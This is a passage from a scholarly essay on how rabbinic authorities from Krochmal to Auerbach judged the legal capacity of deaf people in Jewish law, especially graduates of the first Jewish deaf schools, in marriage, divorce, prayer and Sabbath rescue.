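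Krochmal had seen his own teachers officiate differently at deaf men's weddings. A brother or other relative who had grown up with the groom and understood his gestures went with him under the wedding canopy. The relative explained the betrothal by gesture, and the groom put the ring on the bride's finger. Krochmal remembered a second deaf tailor, in Krakow, who sold the clothes he made and often sued and was sued in the rabbinical court. Many townspeople followed his gestures easily, but even he had married with his brother beside him.

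Yeshivat Chovevei Torah points out that a man without legal standing should not have been able to sue. The Krakow court apparently treated him as the competent merchant he was, regardless of what the codes required. At his later wedding, however, he was treated like any other cheresh.

Krochmal rejected the written formula because guests who knew how clever the tailor was, and who saw him marry with a written text, unlike other deaf men, might take his marriage for a full biblical one. A deaf man's marriage is only rabbinic, so if a hearing man later betrothed the tailor's wife, she would need a get from him. The guests would think this second betrothal was void, because nobody can betroth a married woman, and would let her go on without a get. She would then be living with the tailor while under biblical law she was the other man's wife.

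The danger is real if the tailor's marriage is only rabbinic, but that was the point in dispute. If he had da'at, the guests would be right, and the written ceremony would mislead nobody. Krochmal's fear is a reason to give deaf men a distinctive wedding once their status is settled, but it cannot show that their status is correct.

Krochmal did not discuss the opposite danger, that the tailor might have had da'at, making his marriage biblical. The second man's betrothal would then be void, but a court that followed Krochmal would treat it as binding and might allow the woman to live with a man who was not her husband. Rabbi Elazar's doubt is safer for an unsure court than certainty in either direction, because the court would have to treat both marriages as possibly valid and require a get from each man.

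Yeshivat Chovevei Torah finds the ruling "profoundly sad" because the tailor had to act as if he lacked competence at his own wedding to protect the classification. The correspondent's plan would also have given the witnesses better evidence that the groom knew what he was doing.

### Whether to break the Sabbath for a deaf man

Jacob Hagiz (1620–1674), who worked in Jerusalem, was asked whether one may break the Sabbath to save the life of a cheresh. Jewish law requires people to break the Sabbath to save a life, but one reason the rabbis gave is that the person saved will be able to keep many Sabbaths afterwards, and a cheresh has no duty to keep any.

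Hagiz's argument implied that one may break the Sabbath to save a cheresh, and even a shoteh. But he wrote that one should not act on a conclusion merely because one can construct reasons for it. He said people must pray that no deaf person falls dangerously ill on the Sabbath, because everyone would be slow to help. In an ordinary emergency, it is shameful to stop and ask whether the Sabbath laws permit a rescue, but Hagiz thought this case was different because the commandments do not bind the person in danger.

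The answer is troubling because it weakens the distinction between legal capacity and personhood. The rules on injury protect a cheresh regardless of his abilities, but here his exemption from the commandments counts against him when his life is at stake. A bystander who has to wonder whether a rescue is allowed may wait too long, even though Hagiz did not rule that people should let the cheresh die.

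Hagiz was plainly uneasy. In Yeshivat Chovevei Torah's translation, he then argues that a deaf person lacks nothing but hearing, and learns little from others only because he cannot hear them. He adds that many deaf people are very clever. He recalls a deaf priest, a leading tailor in his town, who had been easy to teach. The man brought his prayer book to services, and when people gestured to him, he knew his place in it and rose with the other priests to bless the congregation.

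Hagiz therefore asked why the law should regard such a man as if he were an animal. He first suggested that the Sages had ranked anyone who lacked one of the higher senses, including the blind, as less than a person. That explanation is ugly, but the comparison with blindness led him to a better argument. A blind man cannot read the written Torah and a deaf man cannot hear it taught, yet both can study it in their minds. Hagiz held that thought can take the place of speech, and he cited the mute men in the academy of Judah ha-Nasi, the compiler of the Mishnah.

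These men were sons of Yohanan ben Gudgada's daughter. They could hear but not speak, and they sat silently in the academy. According to Jewish Virtual Library, Judah prayed for them, and they began to talk and turned out to know the whole Torah. The story is a good warning against judging a mind by its silence. It is less useful to Hagiz as a precedent, because the men had heard every lesson and the law already treated a mute person who can hear as competent.

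If deaf people were like blind people, the commandments might bind them, although the early sages had also disagreed about the blind. Hagiz was afraid to say so, because the cheresh, the shoteh and the minor appear together everywhere in the Talmud. The Tosafot held that rabbinic law obligates the blind even if biblical law exempts them, so he still wondered why the Sages had not imposed at least a rabbinic obligation on the deaf. He concluded that the matter needed more study.

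Krochmal and Hagiz had both met deaf men whose abilities nobody doubted. Neither changed the law, though Hagiz, unlike Krochmal, clearly saw that such men posed a difficulty for it.

### Judging deaf people as a class

Krochmal's refusal to distinguish has a serious case behind it. A marriage affects people who were not at the wedding, and they need to know who is married to whom. They can see that a man neither hears nor speaks, but not the result of a private examination. The evidence about a particular man may also be partial. The correspondent, who was the bride's brother, relied on the townspeople's word that the tailor could read. A judge who did not know the tailor's gestures would have needed a relative to interpret them.

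Abraham suggests that the Sages may have applied a blanket rule even to men who went deaf as adults, so that people would not start drawing distinctions among those deaf from birth. On this account, they knew the rule was wrong about some people and accepted the error to keep the rule clear. This explanation is not in the Talmud, but it would account for the case of the husband in Gittin better than a theory about his mind would.

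Jewish law examines individuals in very similar situations, which undermines this defence. Courts tested the mute husband with questions about fruit, and they tested a cheresh before they let him trade. The Jewish Press notes that the Sages listed signs for recognising a shoteh but gave no criteria for telling competent deaf people from others. Yet they evidently had ways to communicate with a deaf man when his livelihood was at stake. The majority in Gittin nevertheless allowed no test at all. A stricter standard for marriage and divorce is understandable, since a mistake about a get can lead to adultery while a mistake about a coat costs only money, but that would justify a harder test rather than none.

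The defence also depends on how many people the rule misjudges. Few deaf men could read in Krochmal's day, and there were no schools for Jewish deaf children until two centuries later. A rule that misjudged a few exceptional men could seem tolerable for the sake of certainty, at least to people who, unlike the tailor and the wife of the deafened husband, were not harmed by it.

Krochmal's principle does not settle how the law should treat deaf people as a class. A rabbi can refuse to make an exception for one clever deaf man and still argue, as Yeshivat Chovevei Torah does, that deaf people in general are not as the Sages supposed. Under the same principle, the law would then change the status of all deaf people together.

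The argument works only if the Sages' classification was an estimate of what deaf people understand. The hardest case for it is Maimonides' clear-minded husband, who cannot divorce even though the judge knows that the estimate is wrong about him. A defender of the argument has to say that Maimonides kept to a generalisation he believed true of most deaf people. If he would have kept to it regardless of whether it was true, better schools could not change their pupils' legal status unless they also taught them to speak.

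## Graduates of the first Jewish deaf schools

In 1844 the businessman Hirsch Kollisch founded a school for Jewish deaf children at Nikolsburg in Moravia, the region where Krochmal had treated a clever tailor like any other cheresh two centuries earlier. The school moved to Vienna in 1852. A general school for the deaf had existed there since 1779, but according to Yeshivat Chovevei Torah, Jewish children rarely attended such schools before they had one of their own. Kollisch's pupils learned to read lips and speak. When graduates of such schools wanted to marry, rabbis had to decide whether people born deaf who could now talk still counted as lacking da'at.

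Franz Herrmann Czech, a Catholic priest, had suggested the school and chose its first teacher, Joel Deutsch, who ran it until 1888. Loewe (1995), in *The Contribution of Jewish Professional People to the Education of Hearing Impaired*, traces Deutsch's influence on other schools. One of his teachers opened a school at Lemberg in 1871, and another became the first principal at Budapest in 1876. The London school, founded in 1863, brought its principal, Simon Schöntheil, from Vienna. His rule for teachers began "Rarely write, never gesticulate, always speak".

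Many other schools still taught by signs, and a conference of teachers of the deaf in Milan did not decide to promote speech until 1880. Rietveld-van Wingerden and Westerman (2009), in *“Hear, Israel” The involvement of Jews in education of the deaf (1850–1880)*, find that Jews played an important part in the shift to speech and link this to Jewish tradition and its view of deaf people. One possible reason for the link is that the Mishnah defines a deaf person who speaks as a pikeach, so teaching a boy to speak might also give him legal capacity. Teaching him to write would not, because the rabbis in Gittin had ruled that a deaf husband's writing did not help him.

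The schools' success did not necessarily prove anything about people deaf from birth. Barmash cites a thesis by Rabbi Richie Lewis, who found that many of the early schools taught children who had lost their hearing through illness after learning to speak. These children had a head start over children born deaf. A rabbi who visited a classroom and heard the pupils talk might not have known whether they had been born deaf.

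### A graduate who wanted to marry

Hayyim Halberstam (1793–1876), the founder of the Hasidic dynasty of Sanz, was one of the first rabbis to deal with the question. It came from Rabbi Leibusch of Topolya in Hungary, who described people born deaf who had attended a *Taubstummenschule*, a school for the deaf and mute. They could read and write Hebrew and German, they knew how to pray, and they understood almost everything people said to them. They also spoke, and although their speech was at times extremely hard to follow, a listener could work out what they wanted. One of these graduates was asking to marry a hearing woman. Leibusch wanted to know the man's status in marriage, divorce, *halitza*, slaughter, testimony and business.

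Leibusch saw two reasons why the graduates might no longer count as cheresh. They could talk, and they plainly understood the ways of the world. Halberstam rejected the second reason. In a line that Rabbi Shmuel David quotes, he wrote that "all the winds in the world" would not move the Talmud's ruling in Gittin that a deaf husband cannot divorce his wife, however sharp he is and however well he writes.

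Halberstam accepted the first reason. If the graduates spoke a little, even in a stammering way, they had full capacity. The Mishnah counts a deaf person who speaks as a pikeach, and he did not require that the person had learned to speak in the ordinary way. He based his view of how much speech is enough on a responsum by Joseph di Trani.

For Halberstam, speech is the criterion itself, not evidence of anything else. By his reasoning, a pupil who wrote excellent German and Hebrew but could not make himself understood aloud could not contract a biblical marriage, while a weaker student who could say what he wanted could. This formal reading of the category helps deaf people here. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah points out that it is the easiest argument to make, because it leaves every definition in the Talmud unchanged, but also the narrowest, because deaf people must use hearing people's way of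 communicating to gain equal status. Some later rabbis who made the same argument required speech that anyone could easily understand, a much stricter standard than Halberstam's.

Halberstam added an argument that he did not strictly need. Maimonides had written that a deaf child is mute because nobody can learn to speak without hearing. Halberstam reasoned in the other direction that if the graduates speak, they presumably hear a little, which is enough to count them as people who both hear and speak. Rabbi Yehuda Sahala notes that Halberstam connected the case with a dispute over Maimonides' view of a deaf man who speaks. A graduate who heard a little would avoid that dispute. Sahala also cites a later authority, Yehiel Weinberg, who replied that Maimonides restricted a deaf man who speaks only in selling land. Halberstam concluded that anyone who lacks only hearing or only speech is a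 pikeach in any case.

Halberstam's inference that graduates who spoke could hear a little is doubtful as a factual claim about deaf people. David quotes another collection of responsa, the *Beit Shlomo*, which describes a deaf man who heard nothing when people spoke from behind him, so he must have been reading their lips when they faced him. The *Beit Shlomo* still treats him as a pikeach, because he spoke a little. Some pupils at the Jewish schools did have some hearing, and Loewe reports that almost all of these schools trained whatever hearing their pupils had left. Halberstam may therefore have been right that some graduates could hear a little.

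### The pupil's mind or the teacher's

Moses Schick, a leading rabbi in nineteenth-century Hungary, did not think that such teaching gave a deaf person full capacity. According to Sahala, he did grant that nobody in the Talmud's time could teach deaf people to speak. He accepted that the rabbis were describing the conditions of their own day, and that their definitions therefore proved nothing about the new graduates.

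Schick nevertheless ruled that a graduate could not divorce his wife. He drew his proof from Rav Kahana's rejected ruling on written instructions for a get, which even its defenders had limited to men who could once hear. Schick reasoned that if this leniency never extended to a man born deaf, learning to communicate does not make him a pikeach.

Schick's reason, in the Hebrew that Rabbi Elisha Ancselovits quotes, was that what a person born deaf writes is "like the act of a monkey". In Schick's view, it contains only what habit and teaching have imprinted on the writer, who has no free choice and no free mind. Schick's sentence concerns writing, but Rabbi David Golinkin, in Schechter Institutes' *Evolving Attitudes Towards the Handicapped in Jewish Law* (2002), takes it to cover speech as well, and the reasoning applies equally to both.

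The comparison is insulting, but the problem Schick raised is real. A correct answer shows that somebody understood the question, but that may be the person who prepared the answer rather than the person who gave it. Jewish courts had already faced this problem with the husband whose wife coached him for his divorce.

A school for the deaf could make it harder for a visitor to tell how much of the thinking behind a pupil's good answers was his own. Hearing children pick up words from many people who are not trying to teach them, but a deaf pupil might have learned nearly all his words from one teacher, who chose them, practised them with him and knew what visitors were likely to ask. The difficulty is most serious in divorce, because a husband must give a get of his own will. Even accurate answers do not show what he wants if they only reproduce his training.

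Schick compared the graduate to a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor who writes a get while an adult stands over him. As Sahala explains it, the writer in that case adopts the adult's intention. A deaf person who has learned to write is then in the same position as if his teacher were always standing beside him. Schick thought this was enough for some legal purposes but not for divorce.

An important weakness in the comparison is that Rav Huna's adult is in the room and knows which woman the get is for, while a teacher in Vienna may never have heard of the woman his former pupil marries ten years later. Such a teacher cannot have supplied the pupil's intention to marry or divorce her. He may have taught the pupil what marriage is, but hearing people also learn this from others.

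Schick's second reason for excluding divorce was that marriage and divorce, unlike an ordinary purchase, affect a person's whole life and therefore require a broad understanding of life, which he thought the pupils lacked. This is a claim about how much they understood, and a court could examine it case by case. Schick's standard was also higher than the one others had applied to hearing people. Yom Tov Lipman Heilpern, for instance, thought that a man could marry if he understood only that money buys things.

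Ancselovits argues that Schick cannot have meant the monkey comparison literally, because a person who writes down what he wants shows will and intention. He concludes that by da'at Schick meant the ability to act responsibly. This reconciles the two reasons, since someone who follows his training without a broader understanding of life may express a wish and still be unfit to answer for its consequences. But Ancselovits is defending his own theory that da'at means responsibility, and Schick's words about habit and imprinting read more naturally as doubt that the pupil thinks for himself.

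Teaching methods also bear on the objection. Loewe writes that most schools for the deaf long taught language by "constructive" methods, which were highly structured and based on grammar. Pupils taught this way might well have produced correct sentences without being able to use them freely. But he adds that five of the six leading Jewish schools taught language more naturally, closer to how hearing children learn it, and used the same textbooks as ordinary schools. If so, Schick's description fits these schools less well than others of the period. In the twentieth century, Shlomo Zalman Auerbach rejected that description outright, based on what deaf people could do.

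Schick treated speech only as evidence of a mind, and he thought taught speech was bad evidence. Halberstam did not need to answer him, because on the formal reading it does not matter how a person learned to speak or how much he understands of what he says. But a pupil who had merely learned to produce a few phrases would have legal capacity under Halberstam's criterion without understanding them, and most people would want some further check before he married.

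### A boy who lost his hearing at two and a half

In the autumn of 1884, Simhah Bunim Sofer of Pressburg, grandson of Moses Sofer (the Hatam Sofer), replied to Rabbi Mordechai Horowitz, who had written about his own son. The boy had been bright and had spoken clearly until he was two and a half, when he fell seriously ill for two months. When he recovered, he could not hear or speak. The doctors could do nothing, and the only option left was to send him to a school for the deaf in Vienna or Pest.

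Horowitz's difficulty was the food. Jews ran both schools, but Sofer described them as supervised by "innovators", meaning reformers. Orthodox Jews in Hungary had refused meat from the reformers' slaughter for years, so the boy would be eating meat that his father considered forbidden.

Horowitz wanted to permit it. He thought it obvious that if the boy learned to speak, with difficulty and the help of gestures, and came to understand prayer and business, he would owe all the commandments like any other Jew. Sofer did not think this was obvious. He cited Krochmal on the tailor, and he read the word "never" in the Mishnah about the deafened husband as including a man who is clearly intelligent to everyone.

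But he treated pupils of the new schools as a separate question, because they spoke. He thought their speech might be only a skill acquired by habit, no different in kind from the gestures they already made. Or the pupils might have the status of a cheresh who has recovered, to whom the Talmud gives full capacity. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah calls the second option something of a legal fiction, since the pupil, though educated, still cannot hear.

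Sofer then recalled that his father, Abraham Samuel Benjamin Sofer, had several times said he was unsure whether such people were exempt from the commandments. Once, when the father was in Vienna, the teachers at the school for the deaf invited him to see their work. He was astonished at what the pupils had learned and began to wonder whether they had full da'at. The son seemed to remember that his father had also asked the teachers to get the pupils *tefillin*, the leather boxes containing biblical verses that Jewish men wear for weekday morning prayer. Sahala writes that the father bought the tefillin himself, but the responsum mentions only the request.

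The Hebrew describes the pupils who impressed the father as deaf people who "do not speak". If the description is exact, he was impressed by their understanding rather than their speech, which suggests that he accepted the factual reading. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah also interprets him this way, and notes that it is unclear how he would have dealt with the ruling in Gittin. His son used the story to support a doubt about pupils who did speak, so the two men may have been unsure about different people.

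The responsum does not name the school or date the visit. Golinkin places the visit around 1850 at the Vienna Institute for the Deaf and Dumb. If that date is right, the school must have been the general one, because the Jewish school was still in Nikolsburg. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah presumes it was the Jewish school, which would put the visit between 1852 and the father's death in 1871.

The request for tefillin suggests the Jewish school, since it makes sense only if the school had many Jewish boys. The remark that the pupils did not speak is evidence against this, because the Jewish school was known for teaching speech, but a rabbi of that time might have described any deaf child as one who does not speak. The Jewish school is still more likely, and if it is the right one, Golinkin's date is too early.

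Sofer had also learned that Schick had written on the subject and had ended in doubt. According to Sofer, Schick held that a graduate might still lack da'at, that Jews should not eat meat he had slaughtered, and that he should not be counted in a minyan. According to Sahala, however, Schick treated graduates as competent except in marriage and divorce. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the competence covered only acts that any cheresh could perform under supervision.

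David reads the Sofers' doubt narrowly, as concerning only pupils whose speech hardly anyone could understand. He thinks both men would have accepted a graduate who spoke intelligibly and understood everyday affairs. In support, he cites a passage in which Moses Sofer wrote that simpletons, like deaf people, lack da'at without being mad, so any sign of a clear mind in them counts. That principle would favour the graduates, but Moses Sofer was writing about simpletons, and his grandson never claimed that it resolved the case before him.

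Sofer treated speech as partly a criterion and partly evidence of understanding. For him, a graduate who could speak no longer belonged to the class that Krochmal refused to divide, but he still wanted to know whether the graduate understood what he was saying. Sofer required more than Halberstam did, and he was less sure than Schick that taught speech came without understanding.

### Sending him to the school anyway

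Sofer argued that Horowitz could send his son to the school whichever view of the boy's status was right.

If education makes a deaf boy a pikeach, the school will bring him to a life of keeping the commandments, and Sofer held that one could even feed him forbidden food by hand for this purpose. If he remains a cheresh however well he learns to speak, he will never owe the commandments. Sofer's reply to two possible objections, that the boy is better off staying as he is than eating forbidden meat and that such food dulls a child's heart, was that they concern someone who will later owe the commandments.

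The argument shows how a rabbi could act while admitting doubt. Its effect also went beyond the ruling on status, because a father who followed the advice would give his son the education that might one day prove the cautious view wrong. Sofer wrote that he had found a remedy for deaf people, and he wished the boy understanding and an end to his suffering.

### What doubt requires of the graduate

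In practice, a ruling that a graduate's legal competence was in doubt gave him most of the burdens of both competence and incompetence. He had the duties of a pikeach, a legally competent person, but could not rely on having a pikeach's legal powers.

The reason is that doubts about biblical law call for strictness, which here means guarding against whichever mistake would break the law. Because the graduate may have da'at, he may be obligated to put on tefillin, fast on the Day of Atonement and keep the Sabbath, so he must do all three. But he may also lack da'at, so anyone who relies on him to act for them may be left without a valid act.

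Suppose a graduate joins nine hearing men for morning prayers. He must pray, because he may be obligated to. The nine cannot count him as the tenth man, because he may not qualify. If he says a blessing that the others are required to say, they must repeat it themselves. The same uncertainty about his mind obliges him to pray and prevents the others from relying on him, without contradiction.

Yeshivat Chovevei Torah notes that the requirement of ten for a minyan is only rabbinic, and that rabbinic law normally allows leniency in cases of doubt. By that rule, the nine men could have counted the graduate as their tenth, and Sofer does not explain why they should not. One possible reason is that the graduate had certainly been a cheresh before he went to school, and the law tends to assume that a known status continues until someone proves that it has changed. Sofer's summary of Schick suggests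 this reason, since it requires people to be as strict about the graduate as they were originally. The result was harsh for the graduate, who had to come to synagogue with the other men but could not complete their number.

Marriage was manageable even when the graduate's legal capacity was in doubt. If he betrothed a woman, the marriage might be biblically valid, so she could not marry anyone else without a get from him. His get might be invalid because he lacked da'at, but then the betrothal would have had no biblical force either. The rabbis in Yevamot had already observed that the divorce was as valid as the marriage, as long as his mind was in the same state on both occasions.

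This reasoning did not help a woman whose tie to the deaf man came from someone else's act. If his hearing brother died childless, the widow needed *halitza* from the deaf man before she could marry anyone else. Because he might lack da'at, the release might be void, so the court's caution fell mainly on the widow, who could not safely remarry even though nobody doubted her own capacity.

### The hidden treasure

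Azriel Hildesheimer, a leading Orthodox rabbi in Germany, took up the question two years after Sofer in articles for the Jewish newspaper *Jüdische Presse*. An editor later compiled the articles into a responsum and translated it into Hebrew. Hildesheimer described graduates who differed from other people only in that they could not hear and spoke with a stammer, and who understood business as well as anyone. He reported that some authorities of the day gave such a graduate full legal capacity, some still classed him with the shoteh, and some considered his status doubtful.

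Hildesheimer thought the whole matter depended on the factual question of whether the intellect of a cheresh is damaged, or is normal in itself but shut away, "like a hidden treasure". He wrote that non-Jews had generally believed it was damaged until the beginning of the nineteenth century. He credited the change to Viktor August Jäger, whom he called the redeemer of people who have only four senses. Jäger published a guide to educating deaf children, and Golinkin dates the words that Hildesheimer quoted to 1832. According to Jäger, deaf people have everything they need to acquire speech: an intellect capable of learning language, the necessary organs, senses that can take in its forms, and means of communicating with others.

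Hildesheimer's second expert was Johann Eichinger, who headed an institution for the deaf at Linz in Austria. Eichinger held that deaf people have the same power of intellect as everyone else, but that it is harder to awaken and develop. Golinkin reports that Hildesheimer used this to explain the older law, reasoning that the Sages and Maimonides had classed deaf people with the insane because nobody in their time knew how to teach them.

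He concluded that "reality" had proved Schick wrong. He sided with Halberstam and with Yehezkel Hefetz, whose book on the deaf, *Melekhet Heresh*, also favoured full legal capacity for graduates.

The weaker part of this reply is its reliance on Jäger and Eichinger. They made their living from teaching deaf people, so they had reason to think well of what teaching could do, and a general statement that deaf people can learn does not show that a particular pupil has understood. Schick could have accepted that some pupils had a normal capacity and still asked whether the school had developed it or merely trained them to perform. Hildesheimer's description of graduates at work is better evidence, because a teacher who can prepare a pupil for an examination still cannot prepare him for every customer who bargains over a price. If deaf graduates did business as sensibly as hearing people, year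 after year, it would be very hard to maintain that they were only repeating lessons.

Even if deaf people who never went to school have a normal intellect, as the image of a hidden treasure suggests, they may not have full legal capacity. A hearing infant also has a normal intellect, yet he lacks da'at until he grows up. Eichinger argued that someone has to awaken a deaf person's intellect. On this account, an uneducated deaf adult resembles a child whose development has stopped for lack of teaching, and could lack da'at for the time being without having a defective mind.

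Hildesheimer treats speech as evidence of mind, but his ruling concerns only people who can speak. According to Golinkin, he concluded that a deaf person who speaks and shows normal intelligence is legally competent. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah therefore groups him with the rabbis who changed a person's status only because he had learned to talk. Hildesheimer used the science to answer Schick's objection, and could then apply the old rule that a deaf person who speaks is a pikeach. If speech matters because it is evidence of mind, his reasoning could also have covered pupils who show their minds in writing, but he did not challenge the ruling in Gittin.

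David gives a very different account of Hildesheimer's final position. He quotes lines from the same responsum in which the writer inclines to treat graduates as full chereshim. The writer says the rabbis of the Talmud surely knew that deaf people could learn to pronounce a little, but also knew that this would not give them complete da'at. David attributes this view to Hildesheimer and argues against it. The lines contradict both Hildesheimer's stated agreement with Halberstam and the explanation of the Talmud that Golinkin reports. They may come from an opponent whose views Hildesheimer was setting out, or from an earlier article that the editor included. Hildesheimer's reply to Schick is clear enough to support the usual account, in which he favoured full capacity.

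### Learning what one did not know before

Alexander Heilprin (1825–1904), who worked in Brody and Lemberg, faced the case of a widow who needed *halitza* from a deaf man. The man had attended a special school and could read, lip-read, and do business. If Heilprin had left his status in doubt, the widow could not have relied on the ceremony.

Heilprin, whose reasoning Barmash translates, thought that when the Sages said a cheresh lacks a sound mind, they were describing someone who does not know what people are saying to him and understands only what he gathers from gestures. In his view, such a person has to work everything out for himself, his weak mind can reach only so far, and he cannot properly take in a matter from someone else. An educated deaf person can learn from others because he sees the words on a speaker's lips, and in this way he "gains knowledge of what he did not know previously".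 Heilprin wrote that everyone would agree that an educated deaf person is of completely sound mind.

Jacob Hagiz had already suggested that deaf people learn little from others only because they cannot hear them. Heilprin made this central to the definition. He argued that da'at depends on being able to learn from other people, and that deafness matters because it usually prevents this. On this view, if a school enables deaf people to learn from others in another way, the reason for the old classification no longer applies.

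This also answers Schick better than an appeal to experts does. Schick feared that a pupil could give back only what his teacher had put in. If the graduate reads a stranger's lips, learns that the price of flour has gone up and changes his order, he has learned something his teacher never knew. The teacher gave him the skill of lip-reading, much as a parent gives a child a language. A court can test whether a man can do this by telling him something new and seeing what he does with it. The test would have exposed the husband whose wife had taught him to say "yes", because he could not have dealt with a question she had not foreseen.

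Deuteronomy gives the brother words to say in the ceremony of *halitza*, so the man probably had some speech. But Heilprin's argument depends on what the man could understand, not on how well he spoke, and speech is at most one way of showing understanding. Of these rabbis, Heilprin most clearly adopts the factual reading.

Heilprin is too confident that everyone would agree. The deafened husband in Gittin could read and write, so he too could learn from others what he had not known before. By Heilprin's definition he had full da'at, yet Maimonides barred him from divorcing even though his mind was clear. Halberstam had avoided this conflict by relying on speech, which the husband lacked. Heilprin could avoid it only by treating the Talmud's ruling as a special rule about divorce, or as one made without this kind of schooling in mind.

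Heilprin also left deaf people who did not read lips in the old category, because he assumed that gestures let a person understand only what he could have worked out for himself. That may be true of improvised pointing and nodding, but people can tell each other anything in a developed sign language, so later knowledge makes his distinction hard to defend. Barmash notes that he limited his decision to the case before him, which concerned one man and one widow.

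## Twentieth-century rulings

By the middle of the twentieth century, deaf graduates held responsible jobs and studied religious texts in depth, and most rabbis no longer accepted Schick's claim that such people only repeated what their teachers had taught them. This made the Talmud harder to defend, because if a deaf man's mind was plainly sound, the Sages had either misjudged people like him or excluded him for some other reason. Isaac Herzog, Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, Ovadia Yosef and Moshe Feinstein all ruled on educated deaf people without saying that the Sages had made a mistake. Each avoided saying so in a different way, and his approach largely determined how far he could change a deaf person's status.

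### Schooling as a cure

Herzog (1888–1959), a chief rabbi of Israel, considered the case of a deaf man who worked for the newspapers. Rabbi Toledano, the chief rabbi of Tel Aviv-Jaffa, had written a pamphlet about graduates of deaf schools. According to Herzog's responsum, which Yeshivat Chovevei Torah translates, Toledano held that the view giving graduates full legal capacity had been rejected and was too weak even to create a doubt. Even a doubt would have obliged the man to keep the commandments.

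Herzog answered first by counting the authorities who had discussed such graduates. Nobody had done so before Halberstam's generation, so the older codes could not settle the matter. Of the five rabbis listed in Yehezkel Hefetz's book on the deaf, some gave graduates full capacity, some considered their status doubtful, and only a minority kept them in the old category. Five opinions were enough for Herzog, who needed only to show that the question was open and thought it wrong to disregard even one of them.

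Herzog then turned to the man himself, who spoke a little, took part in ordinary working life and held a position of responsibility. He could not see how the Talmud's description of a weak and unclear mind applied to such a man. He suggested that the man's education was a cure. The Sages never said that a cheresh cannot recover, and the Mishnah allows a man who became a cheresh and then recovered to deliver a get. Earlier authorities did not know of this cure, so their rulings could not settle whether it worked.

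An obvious objection is that the man in the Mishnah regained his hearing, whereas a school's pupils remain deaf. Herzog's view has some support in the Hebrew, where the verb for recovering means to become a pikeach. Lau points out that rabbinic writing uses this word, whose root means "open", sometimes for hearing and sometimes for intelligence. If recovery means gaining understanding, a school can bring it about. But this assumes that the Sages excluded the cheresh because of his mind, which a defender of the formal reading would deny.

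Herzog also saw a problem in Maimonides' case of the husband who cannot divorce although his mind is clear. If the man's writing shows a sound mind, Herzog asked, why does he not count as a person with da'at? He thought that even an explicit verse excluding the cheresh would not settle the matter, because it could be read as excluding only a cheresh whose writing does not show a sound mind. A deaf man who proved his understanding would then be a pikeach for as long as he showed it, much like a shoteh in a lucid interval. Herzog found this idea too novel to adopt, and concluded instead that the rulings in Maimonides and the Talmud concerned people without the kind of schooling that existed in his own day.

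That answer works well for someone deaf from birth but less well for the husband in Gittin. He had grown up hearing and could write, so a lack of schooling cannot explain why his wife remained bound to him.

Herzog ruled that the graduates' status was in doubt, though he wrote that he would have given them full capacity if he had thought his opinion weighty enough to decide the question. Readers who rely on the English can easily miss this caution. In the translation of his best-known sentence in Sefaria's *The Status of the Deaf in Jewish Law*, Herzog calls modern education "a full remedy", but the Hebrew words in the middle, "and in any case it is a doubt", are left out.

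The man in Herzog's case spoke a little, but Yeshivat Chovevei Torah observes that Herzog seems not to want to base his argument on speech. David goes further and thinks Herzog's reasoning would cover an intelligent deaf man who did not speak at all. This seems right, since a cure by education does not depend on the pupil's voice. But Herzog left even the speaking man's status in doubt, so his reasoning would give a silent man no firmer status.

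### Auerbach on responsibility

Auerbach (1910–1995), who worked in Israel, recalled a question about a deaf young man with a very sharp mind and a regular study partner. Talmud students traditionally learn in pairs and argue over the text, so a student has to answer objections that no teacher has prepared him for. The young man spoke haltingly, as deaf pupils did when they learned speech from lip movements. Auerbach ruled that he was a pikeach. Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, another leading authority and a relative of Auerbach's by marriage, was also asked about such a case, and the two men agreed.

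Auerbach was more troubled than Herzog by the old rule itself. He found it hard to believe that a sharp and capable deaf man had a weak mind, or to see how the Sages knew to exempt such a man, since they had not derived the exemption from a verse or a received tradition. But he took the rule to be true, so he thought the Sages must have had a reason. He proposed that they knew, in their great wisdom, that a person who neither hears nor speaks cannot be regarded as responsible for his actions. The law therefore disregards what he does, even if he seems to us to act with full understanding.

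On this account, a person can be intelligent and still lack the quality that the law requires. Auerbach thought the reasoning was strong enough to apply to non-Jews as well, whom Jewish law holds to a small number of basic laws, traditionally traced to Noah, including bans on murder and theft. He found no difference between Jews and non-Jews in how the law defines a "man" for these purposes. A deaf non-Jew who did not speak would therefore not be answerable under those laws, however clever he was.

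The claim is hard to assess because Auerbach does not explain what the silent man lacks. People normally hold someone responsible if he knows what he is doing and what will follow, and Auerbach was willing to suppose that the deaf man knew both. Perhaps a responsible person must be able to answer for his conduct when others question him. That would explain why speech matters and why ordinary people must be able to understand it, but a man who can write can also answer questions. Auerbach defends the account mainly by arguing that the rule must have had some justification, which will persuade only those who already accept the rule.

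Yeshivat Chovevei Torah suggests that Auerbach's wording, that one cannot "see" such a person as responsible, describes society more than medicine. If so, the rule should weaken when society changes. The deaf man in Herzog's case held a position of responsibility, so somebody evidently did regard him as responsible. Auerbach did not argue that social change weakens the rule. He had explained the rule in a way that covered intelligent deaf people, so he could not use their intelligence to release them from it. The only question left was whether the young man counted as someone who speaks.

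Auerbach held that a deaf man whom ordinary people can understand counts as speaking, even if his lips move differently from everyone else's, and is a pikeach in all matters. He did not know how to decide the case of a man understood only by those used to talking with him. He dismissed Schick's theory because some deaf people of his own time had become better educated than their teachers.

### Infants born in the eighth month

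Auerbach's correspondent had quoted the *Divrei Malkiel*, an earlier collection of responsa, which traces the status of the cheresh to a law that Moses received at Sinai. The argument was that otherwise the Sages would have been mistaken about deaf people because they did not know they could be taught, and nobody may say that the Sages made such a mistake.

Auerbach replied with a different explanation from the one about responsibility. He wrote that deaf people may have been like people of unsound mind before anyone knew how to teach them and develop their minds, but that this is no longer so. He compared them with babies born in the eighth month of pregnancy. The Sages held that such a baby could not survive and gave it the status of a stone, which a person may not pick up on the Sabbath. Incubators now keep these babies alive, and Auerbach thought it would be terrible to go on calling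 them stones.

The comparison lets him change the law without accusing the Sages of error. They were right about the babies of their time, but such babies can now live, so the rule no longer applies. He can say the same of deaf people if lack of teaching really did leave their minds undeveloped.

The medical claim about babies is doubtful, since babies born in the eighth month are more mature than those born in the seventh, who the Sages thought could live. Some babies born in the eighth month must have survived without incubators, just as some deaf people had sharp minds before there were schools. The sons of Yohanan ben Gudgada and Krochmal's tailor are hard to describe as truly of unsound mind. Auerbach's explanation therefore fits deaf people of the past as a class better than it fits every individual.

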